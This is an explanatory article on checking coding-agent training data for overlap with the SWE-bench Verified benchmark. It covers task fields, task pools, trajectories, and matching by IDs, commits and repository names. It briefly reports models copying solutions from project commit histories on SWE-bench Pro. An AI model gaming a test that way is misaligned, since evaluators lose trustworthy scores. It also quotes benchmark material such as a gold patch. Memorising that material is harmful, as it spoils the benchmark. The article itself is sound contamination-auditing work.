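# Checking agent training data for overlap with SWE-bench Verified

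## SWE-bench tasks, agent trajectories and the meaning of contamination

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each taken from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. A coding agent (a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands) gets the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which automated tests grade. The agent's resolved rate is the share of tasks for which every grading test passes. Developers often quote this rate when they release a new model.

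Developers also train their agents on recorded attempts at tasks of the same kind. Training tasks and benchmark tasks mostly come from public pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge. A benchmark task can therefore end up in the training data accidentally, so many developers check for overlap before they report a score. The contents of a task determine what they have to look for.

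### One instance, field by field

A single SWE-bench task is called an instance. The SWE-bench dataset guide lists the fields every instance has. The instance django__django-11451, from the web framework Django, is a convenient example because it is small.

| Field | Content for this instance |
| --- | --- |
| instance_id | django__django-11451: owner, repository, number of the pull request |
| repo | django/django |
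| base_commit | Hash of the Django commit that the agent starts from, before the fix |
| problem_statement | Text of Django's ticket 30556, about a needless database query at login |
| patch | The gold patch: two new lines in django/contrib/auth/backends.py |
| test_patch | The pull request's changes to Django's test files |
| FAIL_TO_PASS | Tests that fail at the base commit and must pass after the fix |
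| PASS_TO_PASS | Tests that pass at the base commit and must go on passing |

There are also links to the issue and the pull request, a version number, a creation date and, in Verified, a difficulty label.

The problem statement began as a ticket in Django's own tracker. Augustin, in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, complained that Django's login code queried the database and ran the password hasher, an expensive step, even when the caller had supplied no username or no password. The ticket goes on to suggest a guard. The gold patch, meaning the human-written fix from the original pull request, adds that same guard, as the copy printed in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows:

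```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

An agent that had never seen Django's later history could still write the gold patch word for word if the issue text in its prompt included it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that suggested fixes are not uncommon in the benchmark. Other researchers have called this "solution leak", but Brand and Denain disagree because real bug reports often come with a proposed fix. A fix in the issue text isn't contamination, since every agent gets the same hint at evaluation time, but it means a training record containing only the issue text may already include the answer.

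The agent never sees the tests. Debian's later copy of the relevant test file, *test_auth_backends.py*, includes `test_authentication_without_credentials`, which is almost certainly the test this pull request added. It tries to log in with no credentials, then with only a username, then with only a password, and checks each time that there are no database queries and that the hasher doesn't run. The test is in a base class that three test classes inherit, so Django's test runner executes it three times. Another test in the file, which looks older, checks that the hasher runs exactly once whether or not the user exists. A careless fix could break that behavior, and the PASS_TO_PASS list is meant to catch this kind of regression.

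This fix has several identifiers. The ticket is 30556, the pull request is 11451, and the commit that closed the ticket is 3ee0834a, according to the ticket's log at Django. The base commit has a different hash. You can't derive one of these identifiers from another without looking it up, and the guide's list of fields has no entry for the merged commit. Issues and pull requests also don't always correspond one to one. OpenAI points out that the pull request behind sympy__sympy-18199 fixed three separate issues in the algebra library SymPy, while the problem statement covers only the last of them. Another dataset could include the same code change under one of the other two issues.

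### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 instances

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran each remaining candidate's new tests with and without the rest of the pull request, and discarded the candidate unless at least one test went from failing to passing. In the notation of *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), where R is the repository before the fix and X* is the gold patch, at least one test must fail on R and pass on R∘X*, the repository with the patch applied. They also discarded candidates that would not install or run, which left 2,294 instances.

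Some SWE-bench tasks turned out to be unfair or impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen instances, with three developers on each. They scored each instance from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue text was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI took the most severe of the three scores and discarded any instance with a 2 or 3 on either scale, or with another major flaw. This removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving roughly 540 instances. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

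Verified is therefore partly a random sample. Almost 1,800 other SWE-bench instances come from the same 12 repositories, and reviewers never saw about 600 of them. A developer could train on all of these other instances and still truthfully report that the data contained no Verified instances.

The 500 tasks are spread very unevenly across 12 repositories. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives the counts for all 12, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives the same figures for the three largest.

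| Repository | Instances | Share of the 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| django/django | 231 | 46.2% |
| sympy/sympy | 75 | 15.0% |
| sphinx-doc/sphinx | 44 | 8.8% |
| matplotlib/matplotlib | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn/scikit-learn | 32 | 6.4% |
| astropy/astropy | 22 | 4.4% |
| pydata/xarray | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest-dev/pytest | 19 | 3.8% |
| pylint-dev/pylint | 10 | 2.0% |
| psf/requests | 8 | 1.6% |
| mwaskom/seaborn | 2 | 0.4% |
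| pallets/flask | 1 | 0.2% |

Training tasks from Django are thus relevant to nearly half the benchmark, and those from Flask to a single instance. One instance accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the resolved rate, or slightly more if an evaluator runs fewer than 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, uses the 484 instances that work on Epoch's infrastructure.

Most of the fixes are short. Reviewers estimated that 39% of the tasks would take under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Brand and Denain report an average of five changed lines for the first group and 14 for the second. Such short fixes make it hard to identify gold patches by searching for matching text, because a guard as simple as Django's could easily appear in unrelated code. The fixes are also old. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so any collection of GitHub history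 that goes back a few years covers that period.

### Trajectories and task pools

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, the commands it issued, the output of its tools and the final patch. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) prints a complete twelve-turn trajectory of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 working on django__django-11905. The agent asks for the first 260 lines of a Django source file, opens the corresponding test file, applies patches, and tries to run its own test with the tool pytest, which finds no tests to run. The agent finishes anyway, and its patch later fails the official tests.

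A record like this contains a lot of Django code that the agent only read, as does a trajectory on any other Django task. The record need not contain the gold patch, because the agent writes its own fix, which may look quite different even when it passes the tests.

Developers generate trajectories from a task pool, a set of tasks that usually come with a runnable copy of each repository and tests that check whether an attempt succeeded. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the text of finished trajectories. Often a stronger teacher model produces these, and the developer keeps only the ones that passed. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as teachers and kept 491 successful trajectories, each about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens long. Fine-tuning on these raised the resolved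 rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Since 491 trajectories can have an effect this large, even a few benchmark tasks among them might have a non-negligible effect on the score.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks in the pool itself instead of imitating finished text. Attempts that pass the tests earn a reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices in those attempts more likely. If a benchmark instance is in the pool, the model may try it many times and be steered each time towards whatever passes the same tests that will later grade it, even if it never sees the gold patch or the tests.

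The evidence an auditor has to check depends on the training method. In fine-tuning on successful attempts, a task that no teacher solved does not appear in the training data, so the task pool overstates the exposure and the trajectories are better evidence. Reinforcement learning produces trajectories during training, and developers may not save them. If they don't, the auditor has to check the list of tasks in the pool.

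The same few public task pools recur in papers on training coding agents. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks from 11 Python repositories, and Pan and colleagues state that they chose these 11 to be separate from the 12 in SWE-bench. Their larger collection, SWE-Gym Raw, has 64,689 issues from 358 repositories but no runnable environments. R2E-Gym starts from individual commits and uses a language model to write the issue text.

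SWE-smith creates tasks by breaking working code, which then has to be repaired. A sample on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, includes the ID `paramiko__paramiko.23f92003.func_basic__8snnsxzv`, which names a repository, a commit and a type of artificial bug. The ID has no pull request number because the task doesn't come from a pull request.

SWE-rebench automates the SWE-bench process on a much larger scale. *SWE-rebench* (2025) reports filtering about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025 down to about 153,400 candidate tasks, before any attempt to install and run them. Its successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), filtered 29.5 million pull requests from 145,000 repositories down to 32,079 runnable tasks in 20 languages. These tasks date from 2014 to 2025, and a little over a fifth are in Python. Scale-SWE is another large Python pool, and the copy on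 Hugging Face covers 854 repository owners. Its IDs look like auth0_auth0-python_pr671. In that format, the Django instance above would be django_django_pr11451, and a search for the SWE-bench spelling would miss it.

### Three questions about contamination

Contamination means that a model was exposed, before evaluation, to information specific to the evaluation tasks or their solutions. People use the word for at least three different findings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

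Someone with access to the training data can check whether it contains an instance by searching the files, though the answer is only as reliable as the search.

The way to find out whether the model remembers the instance is to prompt it for details that the prompt does not supply. A model may have been trained on a ticket once among billions of documents and retained nothing. It may also remember a task that the agent's training data never contained, because the base model (the model before agent training) was trained on Django's history years earlier. For example, OpenAI got GPT-5.2 to produce the two-line guard of django__django-11451 from the task's ID and a fragment of its title, which no search of agent trajectories would have predicted.

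Whether the exposure raised the score is the hardest question to settle. The clean experiment is to train the same model twice, with and without the overlapping records, but few developers will pay for that. Exposure also doesn't raise the score on an instance that the agent would have resolved anyway. The Django example is plausibly such an instance, given what its problem statement contains.

Comparing older tasks with newer ones, which the model is less likely to have seen, takes less work. Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023, splitting the benchmark at the start of that year and showing the models the files that needed editing. Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, while ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.49% and 0.77%. Only GPT-4, which they ran on a quarter of the tasks, did clearly worse on the newer ones. They found these results largely promising. But the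 results are weak evidence about today's agents, because models that fail 95% of tasks have little room to show a benefit from having seen the answers.

An overlap audit of agent training data addresses only the question about files, and only for the files it covers. Developers sometimes present the result as if it also answered the other two questions.

### Where the benchmark stands

OpenAI, which had built Verified with the help of SWE-bench's creators, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because of flawed tasks and contamination. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated why. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The rate among the remaining problems is presumably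 lower, because OpenAI picked the ones that models fail. OpenAI also found contamination in every frontier model it tested. Each could reproduce a gold patch or verbatim details of a problem statement for at least some tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Other groups were also switching to it. For example, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would switch from Verified to Pro.

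OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro in July 2026 because it estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human sign-off judged 200 tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI had earlier found Pro less affected by contamination than Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro, after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI named no successor and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write from scratch.

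Verified has stayed in use in the meantime. In November 2026, *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* ran agents on 100 of its instances and *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* ran them on 40. Papers that train open models also still report Verified scores, probably to allow comparison with earlier work, so the audits continue. The scores can be very close. The registry on Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 77.8% for Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and 77.6% for Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines, which is a difference of one instance out of 500.

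## Listing what has to be compared

Even a good matching method can't find overlap in files it never searches, so the auditor needs to list the files before matching starts. The list has a training side, with all the text the model learned from, and an evaluation side, with everything that identifies or answers a benchmark task.

### Task pools and trajectories

A training mix often draws on several task pools. For example, *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from four public pools to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

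| Task pool | Tasks | Repositories | Successful attempts | Trajectories kept for fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | 5,685 | 2,948 |
| SWE-rebench | 6,542 | 1,429 | 10,861 | 7,157 |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 10 | 18,398 | 2,462 |
| SWE-smith | 14,103 | 114 | 17,901 | none |

Two teacher models supplied the attempts, between 3 and 12 per task. Song and colleagues discarded attempts that failed, ran too long or contained malformed commands. They also dropped tasks that the teachers always or never solved. This left 12,567 trajectories, none of them from SWE-smith, so an auditor of the fine-tuning stage could skip that pool. But the model then went through reinforcement learning, and the auditor would need to know which tasks that stage used. It's safest to list each pool separately for each training stage.

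Reinforcement learning also produces far more text than most developers would think to archive. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard run of 500 steps, each with 32 attempts at 8 tasks, for a total of 128,000 attempts, not counting those the algorithm discards. If nobody saved the attempts, the inventory should record that.

### Why task descriptions are not enough

The easiest check is to compare the descriptions of the training tasks with those of the benchmark tasks. Tmax does this, while WorkBorne searches much more widely. Both projects train agents to work in a command-line terminal and screen their data against benchmarks other than SWE-bench, so they are useful here for their methods.

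Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the 13,565 tasks in the Tmax dataset. Each consists of instructions, source files, a recipe for building the environment and a test script. Ivison and colleagues compared only the instructions. They flagged a task if any run of 13 tokens also occurred in a task description from Terminal-Bench 2.0 or Terminal-Bench Lite, two benchmarks of terminal work. They found no overlap in their own data. Of six other datasets they checked the same way, only TerminalTraj overlapped, by 0.2% with one benchmark and 0.5% with the other.

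Searching the instructions is a reasonable first check for tasks that a model has written from scratch, but it leaves out the environment. In a quality review of the Tmax tasks, a language model acting as judge found that 1,592 of the 14,601 draft tasks (10.9%) had the answer or the tests in their starting files. Ivison and colleagues repaired or dropped these tasks, and the answers were to the training tasks and unrelated to the benchmarks. Still, a search of the instructions would have missed every answer that was only in the files.

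The problem is worse with real repositories. Suppose an agent is working on another Django bug, at a commit later than the fix for django__django-11451, and opens `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. The tool output contains both lines of the gold patch. The agent may also run Django's tests and see the names of tests that grade the benchmark instance, or open the test file itself. The training task's description would match nothing in Verified, because it concerns a different bug.

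In *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also searched the trajectories. They built 7,882 tasks from files a search agent collected on the web, and kept 15,485 trajectories in which the teacher model scored at least 8 out of 10. They looked for 13-word matches in the training instructions, the task metadata and every trajectory, including its reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. They also calculated similarity scores for the instructions and inspected the 33 most similar pairs by hand. Finally, they looked for benchmark names and other marks of origin in the tool outputs and the records of how they built each environment. They found no overlap.

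The files needed a separate check. An average WorkBorne environment has 350 files, and 98.8% of all files are copied directly from the web, so Zhou and colleagues screened downloaded files before using them to build tasks. Screening them first is sensible because one bad file could otherwise end up in several environments and in every trajectory where an agent opens it.

WorkBorne's search covers much more than Tmax's on the training side, but about as little on the evaluation side. Zhou and colleagues searched for the official instructions for 350 benchmark tasks. The 13-word search would miss a trajectory that contained a benchmark's reference solution without its instructions, and only the search for names and marks of origin might catch it. This would be a serious gap for SWE-bench, because its reference solutions are part of the public code of 12 popular projects.

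The inventory should include tool outputs even when developers exclude them from the loss, the error that training reduces. Developers often do this, as Song and colleagues do, so that the model learns to write commands without learning to predict what the computer prints back. But the model still reads the outputs during training, and anything the agent copies from them into a patch counts towards the loss. The exclusion probably weakens the exposure without removing it, so the inventory should also note which parts of a record the loss covers.

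### Derived data and the unit of removal

Developers also turn trajectories into other kinds of training data. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compiles logs of real software and office work into question–answer pairs about long contexts. Some questions ask the model to reproduce a particular passage or file that the agent saw. Others require it to combine evidence from several documents. A third type asks for the contents of a file at some point in a series of edits, which the pipeline works out by replaying the edits.

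If one of these logs were an attempt at django__django-11451, the answer to a question of the third type could be the entire `backends.py` file with the fix applied. The question need not include the issue text or an instance ID, so a search of the task list would miss it.

The cleaning steps can also hide a match. Peng and colleagues clarify users' instructions, edit the content of tool outputs and remove the boilerplate that agent software adds. To protect privacy, they also replace names, file paths and version-control identity fields with invented ones. These steps are reasonable, but each makes a record's origin harder to recognize. The same is true when a language model rewrites an issue, or writes one from a commit as in R2E-Gym. The auditor should therefore search the raw records as well as the finished ones, and every derived record should keep the ID of its source.

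Removing what a search finds also requires that link. Peng and colleagues screened the raw trajectories, the question-answer pairs, the fine-tuning data and about 30 billion tokens of general text. If they flagged a trajectory or any question derived from it, they discarded the whole trajectory and everything derived from it.

Deleting only the matching passage would not work well, because the same code can appear several times in a trajectory. In an attempt at the Django issue, the two-line guard might appear in the agent's reasoning, in the edit command, in the file when the agent rereads it and in the final patch. The wording or indentation may differ each time, so a search could find one copy and miss the others. Even if every copy were deleted, the rest of the trajectory would show which file to open and which function to change.

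For data from task pools, the unit should probably be even larger and include every attempt at a task. Song and colleagues collected up to 12 attempts per task. If one attempt matches a benchmark instance, the others are attempts at that instance too, even if the search missed them. An auditor can remove them all by their shared task ID.

The drawback is that a single false match can discard a lot of data. The code trajectories in TrajLong average about 83,000 tokens, and one match on a license header could remove a whole trajectory. Someone should look at the flagged records before deleting them, at least when there are few. Peng and colleagues give neither their matching thresholds nor the number of trajectories they removed, so it is hard to tell how much usable data they lost.

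### The evaluation side

The evaluation side of the list should include every benchmark whose score the developer intends to report. A benchmark added late in a project is easy to leave out. Ivison and colleagues report that their training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Their overlap check covers neither benchmark. Overlap with Verified is unlikely because the training tasks are synthetic, but the check isn't evidence of that.

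The same check finds 0.0% overlap for the SWE-smith task pool, but only with the two terminal benchmarks. A reader could mistake this figure for evidence that the pool doesn't overlap with SWE-bench.

Benchmark versions also matter. Ivison and colleagues report most of their terminal results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but ran the overlap check against 2.0, reasoning that 2.1 is a modification of it. The difference is probably small, though Peng and colleagues say that version 2.1 revised the task specifications. Searching for both versions would have taken little extra work.

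For SWE-bench Verified, the auditor should list all the fields of each instance, because they turn up in different parts of the training data:

- The problem statement is most likely to appear in a prompt or a copied issue.
- The gold patch can appear in a file the agent read, in an edit or in a final patch.
- The test patch and the test names can appear in test files and test output.
- The instance ID, repository and base commit are usually in the metadata, if the developer kept it.

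The list should also include the merged commit, which the auditor has to look up separately. A match on some of these fields can be much weaker evidence than a match on others. For example, the name of a Django test may appear whenever an agent runs Django's test suite at a later commit, so a match on it shows only that the agent worked in that repository.

### Public attempts at the 500 issues

Anyone can download thousands of recorded attempts at the Verified issues. *XRepoSkill* (Guo, Zhou et al., 2026) used 6,000 trajectories from the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, each labeled pass or fail. They came from 12 models that each attempted all 500 issues with the same simple agent. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) used a public dataset of 5,000 trajectories from 10 models on the same 500 issues. The two sets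 may share some runs, since both include GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6.

A third collection is smaller but has more attempts per issue. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) released AgentLens-Bench, which has 1,815 trajectories on 47 Verified issues. The final patch passed the tests in 1,136 trajectories, or about 24 per issue.

None of these projects trained a coding agent on the records, but the problem arises if someone else does and then reports a score on Verified. Cao studied whether a program can predict early on that an attempt will succeed, and Sahoo and colleagues studied how well agents work in successful attempts. Guo and colleagues distilled the trajectories into written rules for agents. They checked that two other benchmarks shared no issues or repositories with the trajectories, then tested the rules on those benchmarks.

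Such a record overlaps with the benchmark about as directly as possible. It includes the benchmark's issue text and files from the repository at the right commit. A successful record also ends in a patch that passes the grading tests, so the usual filter for successful attempts would keep it.

These records can get into a mixed corpus in several ways. In the simplest, a developer looking for successful coding trajectories downloads a collection without noticing which tasks it covers. Sahoo and colleagues suggest using their quality scores to select better training examples and testing the resulting model on held-out tasks. A developer who selected training examples from AgentLens-Bench this way but then reported a score on all of Verified would have trained on 9.4% of the benchmark.

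A search agent that gathers material from the web could also download such a collection. Zhou and colleagues told theirs to exclude benchmark tasks and solutions, and still screened the files afterwards. According to Ivison and colleagues, Terminal-Universe builds new training environments from public trajectories. This method could turn a benchmark issue into a new task with a new ID. Logs from a commercial coding agent could also contain benchmark tasks, because some of its users may be researchers running SWE-bench.

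A few provenance fields are enough to reveal most of these records, provided that the developer keeps them when converting everything to a common format:

- **Source dataset and revision.** Cao gives both. The dataset is `tarsur385/swebench-verified-trajectories`, and a 40-character hash identifies the exact version. Here the name alone is enough to raise the alarm.
- **Task ID, repository and base commit.** These identify the instance even if someone has renamed the dataset.
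- **Agent and model.** Song and colleagues used MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 as teachers. A trajectory by Claude Opus 4.5 in a corpus like theirs must have come from somewhere else.
- **Parent record.** For derived data, this leads back to the original trajectory.

These fields are hard to reconstruct later. Cao also used a community collection of Terminal-Bench trajectories and established that its sources partly overlapped with those of an earlier dataset, but couldn't tell from the available records whether the two contained the same individual attempts.

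The inventory should also cover text given to the agent at run time, such as the rules from Guo and colleagues. These rules leave the model's weights unchanged, so a search of the training data would not find them. An agent that used them on Verified would still have guidance drawn from attempts at the same 500 issues.

### An inventory to fill in

The last column should say "yes", "no" or "in part", with a reason for anything other than "yes".

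| Item | What to record | Entry | Searched? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task pools | Name, version and number of tasks, for each training stage | | |
| Saved trajectories | Source, agent, model, number of records, parts the loss covers | | |
| Reinforcement learning attempts | Number of attempts, whether anyone saved them | | |
| Derived data | Type, number of records, ID of each parent record | | |
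| Other training text | Source, version and size | | |
| Rules, skills or memory at run time | Source trajectories and their tasks | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | Version; issue text, gold patch, test patch, test names, IDs, commits | | |
| Other benchmarks reported | Name, version and fields, for each | | |
| Public attempts at Verified issues | Collections compared with the training data, with versions | | |

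## Matching instance IDs, commits and repository names

Once the inventory is complete, the auditor can search it for the 500 instances by their identifiers. This check needs only metadata, so it is quick even for a large task pool. It works even if someone has reworded the issues, as long as the identifiers are unchanged.

The auditor first compares raw instance IDs, then a common key made from the repository name and pull request number, then commits, and finally repository names alone.

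### Raw instance IDs

The first step is to look for the 500 IDs in the training metadata. A match is close to conclusive, because an ID like `django__django-11451` is very unlikely to turn up by chance. This step would catch trajectories downloaded from the public leaderboard with their IDs intact.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence than finding one, because task pools format IDs differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Arctic-SWE* when they used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. The table shows an ID from each pool next to one from Verified.

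| Source | Example ID | Common key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | `pallets__flask-5014` | pallets/flask#5014 |
| SWE-rebench | `audreyr__cookiecutter-964` | audreyr/cookiecutter#964 |
| Scale-SWE | `adamchainz_flake8-no-pep420_pr103` | adamchainz/flake8-no-pep420#103 |
| R2E-Gym | `pillow@5908ccc5` | None without a lookup: the ID has no owner or pull request number |

Liu and colleagues call exact ID matching "weak evidence on its own" and argue that no ID from the three pools could equal a Verified ID. That seems too strong for SWE-rebench, since the example above has the same form as Verified's IDs. But they are right about the other two pools, which supply 5,724 of the 7,500 tasks in their main training set. A search for Verified's IDs would therefore miss any Verified instances in about three quarters of that set.

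The auditor should take the 500 IDs from the dataset itself, because lists in papers are easy to miscopy. For example, some of the Verified IDs in *SWE-Replay* (2026) lose one of their two underscores when software converts the PDF to text. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) lists its 50 Verified tasks as numbers under a repository prefix, so a reader has to reassemble the IDs.

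### A common key

The second step converts every ID to the same form: the owner and repository name in lowercase, followed by the pull request number. This short Python function handles three of the four formats in the table:

```python
import re

PATTERNS = [
    r"([^_]+)__(.+)-(\d+)",    # SWE-bench, SWE-rebench
    r"([^_]+)_(.+)_pr(\d+)",   # Scale-SWE
]

def common_key(instance_id):
    for pattern in PATTERNS:
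        match = re.fullmatch(pattern, instance_id.lower())
        if match:
            owner, name, number = match.groups()
            return f"{owner}/{name}#{number}"
    return None
```

This function converts both `django__django-11451` and `django_django_pr11451` to `django/django#11451`. GitHub owner names normally contain no underscores, so the first underscore marks the end of the owner's name even if the repository name also contains underscores. Lowercasing is safe because GitHub ignores case in names. If the metadata has separate fields for the repository and the pull request, it's better to use those than to parse the ID.

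The function returns `None` for an ID it can't parse, such as R2E-Gym's. The auditor should count these records as unresolved. If a script silently skips them, the report will show "no matches" for tasks that nobody compared.

A well-formed key can still miss a match if the project has moved. The HTTP library Requests was `kennethreitz/requests` for years before it became `psf/requests`, and a task pool built from an old archive of GitHub activity might still use the earlier name. Pull requests keep their numbers after a rename or transfer, so only the repository name in the key is wrong.

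GitHub normally redirects a repository's old name to its current one, and its record for the repository includes a numeric ID that stays the same through renames and transfers. An auditor can look up each distinct repository once and use that ID in the key instead of the name. The redirect fails if the repository is gone or if someone has created a new one under the old name, so those cases need a manual check.

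Forks are harder to match because a fork, which is a copy of a repository under another owner, numbers its own pull requests from the beginning. The fix in django/django#11451 could therefore appear in a fork as pull request 12, and its key would not match the original. GitHub records the parent of a fork made with its fork button, so the auditor can at least flag every training repository whose parent is one of the 12 benchmark repositories. A copy that someone uploaded as a new repository has no such record.

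Some pools may use the issue number instead of the pull request number. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so this causes missed matches but no false ones. But Django numbers its tickets separately, so ticket 11451 would be a different bug from pull request 11451, and a key made from ticket numbers could produce a false match.

### Base and fix commits

Commit hashes are useful for matching records that lack an owner or a pull request number. Git calculates a commit's hash from its contents and history, so a commit keeps the same hash under every repository name and in every fork. The auditor should compare each training hash with both the base commit and the merged fix of every instance, since it isn't always obvious which of the two a pool records.

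A training task with the same fix commit contains the same change, whatever its ID. If only the base commit matches, the task starts from the same version of the code but may concern a different bug. SWE-smith, for example, can create many artificial bugs from one commit. Someone therefore needs to look at the task to see whether the bug is the same.

A missing match is less informative, because the same fix can have several hashes. Squashing a pull request replaces its commits with a single new one, and rebasing gives the commits new hashes. The auditor should therefore collect the hashes of both the contributor's original commits and the merged one.

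Datasets also define the base commit differently. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the state of the target branch immediately before the merge. Another pipeline might use the commit from which the contributor started work, which could be weeks older. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes looking for pairs of consecutive commits that together resolve an issue, with the older one as the base. So two datasets can include the same fix with different base commits.

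Some pools contain shortened hashes. The R2E-Gym example has eight characters, so the auditor has to compare it with the first eight characters of each full hash. This rarely causes false matches, because there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings of that length. Comparing 1,000 hashes from Verified with 20,000 from a training set would produce about 0.005 accidental matches on average.

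A convenient way to run this step is to download all 12 repositories with their full histories, including the pull request branches, and look up every training hash in each of them. This works even if the auditor doesn't know which repository a training task is listed under. If the task's base commit exists in Django's history, the task comes from Django or from a copy that kept that history. The lookup catches many of the renames and forks that the key misses. It fails when someone has copied the files into a new repository without the history, in which case the auditor has to compare the code itself.

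### Repository names alone

The last and broadest step compares the repositories in the training data with the 12 in Verified. A training set can't contain a Verified task without containing its repository, so if the names are reliable and none match, there can't be an exact-instance match either. If some do match, the auditor can return to the keys and commits for those repositories.

The auditor should compare full names, including both owner and repository, because a search for "flask" would also find the many extensions with Flask in their names. But R2E-Gym's IDs contain only the bare repository name, so a comparison of full names would miss all of its tasks. To include them, the auditor can make a table by hand that maps each bare name to its full name. This takes a few minutes because R2E-Gym has only ten repositories.

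Matching repository names misses code that one project has copied from another. The Python installer pip, for example, includes its own copy of Requests. An agent working on a project can also open the installed copies of its dependencies, and several of Verified's 12 projects are among the most widely used Python libraries. A training set with no tasks from `psf/requests` could therefore still contain a lot of its code.

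If a trajectory has lost all its metadata, file paths in the tool outputs may identify the project. A path such as `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` makes the origin fairly clear. The auditor should run the text and code search on any trajectories that are still unidentified, and report how many there were.

### The screening in Arctic-SWE

Liu and colleagues describe their own check in enough detail to test how far it reaches. They started with 21,099 tasks from the three pools and made three training sets:

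- The main set has 7,500 tasks that passed both an automated test run and a review by a language model.
- A control set, also of 7,500 tasks, consists mostly of tasks that the model rejected.
- The third set has 4,889 tasks whose tests were too lenient, and which Liu and colleagues used with both the original tests and stricter ones.

They compared each set with Verified by instance ID and by repository, and found no matching IDs. Only one of Verified's 12 repositories, `pallets/flask`, appeared. The main set contains Flask's pull request 3684 and the control set contains 3574, while the only Flask instance in Verified comes from pull request 5014. The third set contains nothing from any of the 12 repositories.

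The repository comparison is fairly strong evidence that none of the three sets contains a Verified instance. The ID comparison adds little, for the reasons above. The result depends on the repository names being correct, and Liu and colleagues don't say how they resolved R2E-Gym's bare names or whether they followed renames. They also report no comparison of text or code, so they could have missed a Verified fix in a fork or an unrelated repository.

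They argue that the Flask overlap is harmless because it is one task in 7,500. This is reasonable, since practice on one Flask bug could affect at most the single Flask instance among the 483 they evaluate. They add that the main set and the control set each contain one Flask task, so the overlap can't explain the difference between them. This second argument supports the comparison between the two sets but doesn't apply to the 65.0% that their 4-billion-parameter model scored on Verified.

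The largest gap is that Liu and colleagues report screening only against Verified, although they used Verified to choose between versions of their models and kept SWE-bench Pro as the test set. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.0% to 38.3% on one version of Pro and from 37.9% to 59.7% on a second. Overlap is possible because the training pools cover many Python repositories and 237 problems in the second version come from Python projects. Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licenses for Pro partly to discourage companies from training on them. This may make overlap less likely, but it doesn't replace a check, which would have involved only 11 more repository names.

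The screening also may not cover one of the paper's main results. Before building the three sets, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on 3,606 unmodified R2E-Gym tasks and reached 62.0% on Verified. They don't list these tasks among the sets they screened.

Their other figures imply that the screening covered 3,515 of the 3,606 tasks, or 97.5%. The remaining 91 failed the automated test run or could not be measured. The language model accepted 2,086 of the 3,515, which are all in the main set. It rejected or failed to judge the other 1,429, which are all in the control set.

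The remaining 91 tasks are unlikely to change the conclusion. R2E-Gym's tasks come from only ten repositories, so the screening could have missed a Verified repository only if all of that repository's tasks were among the 91. The paper could have settled this with one more sentence, but readers have to combine two appendices to work it out.

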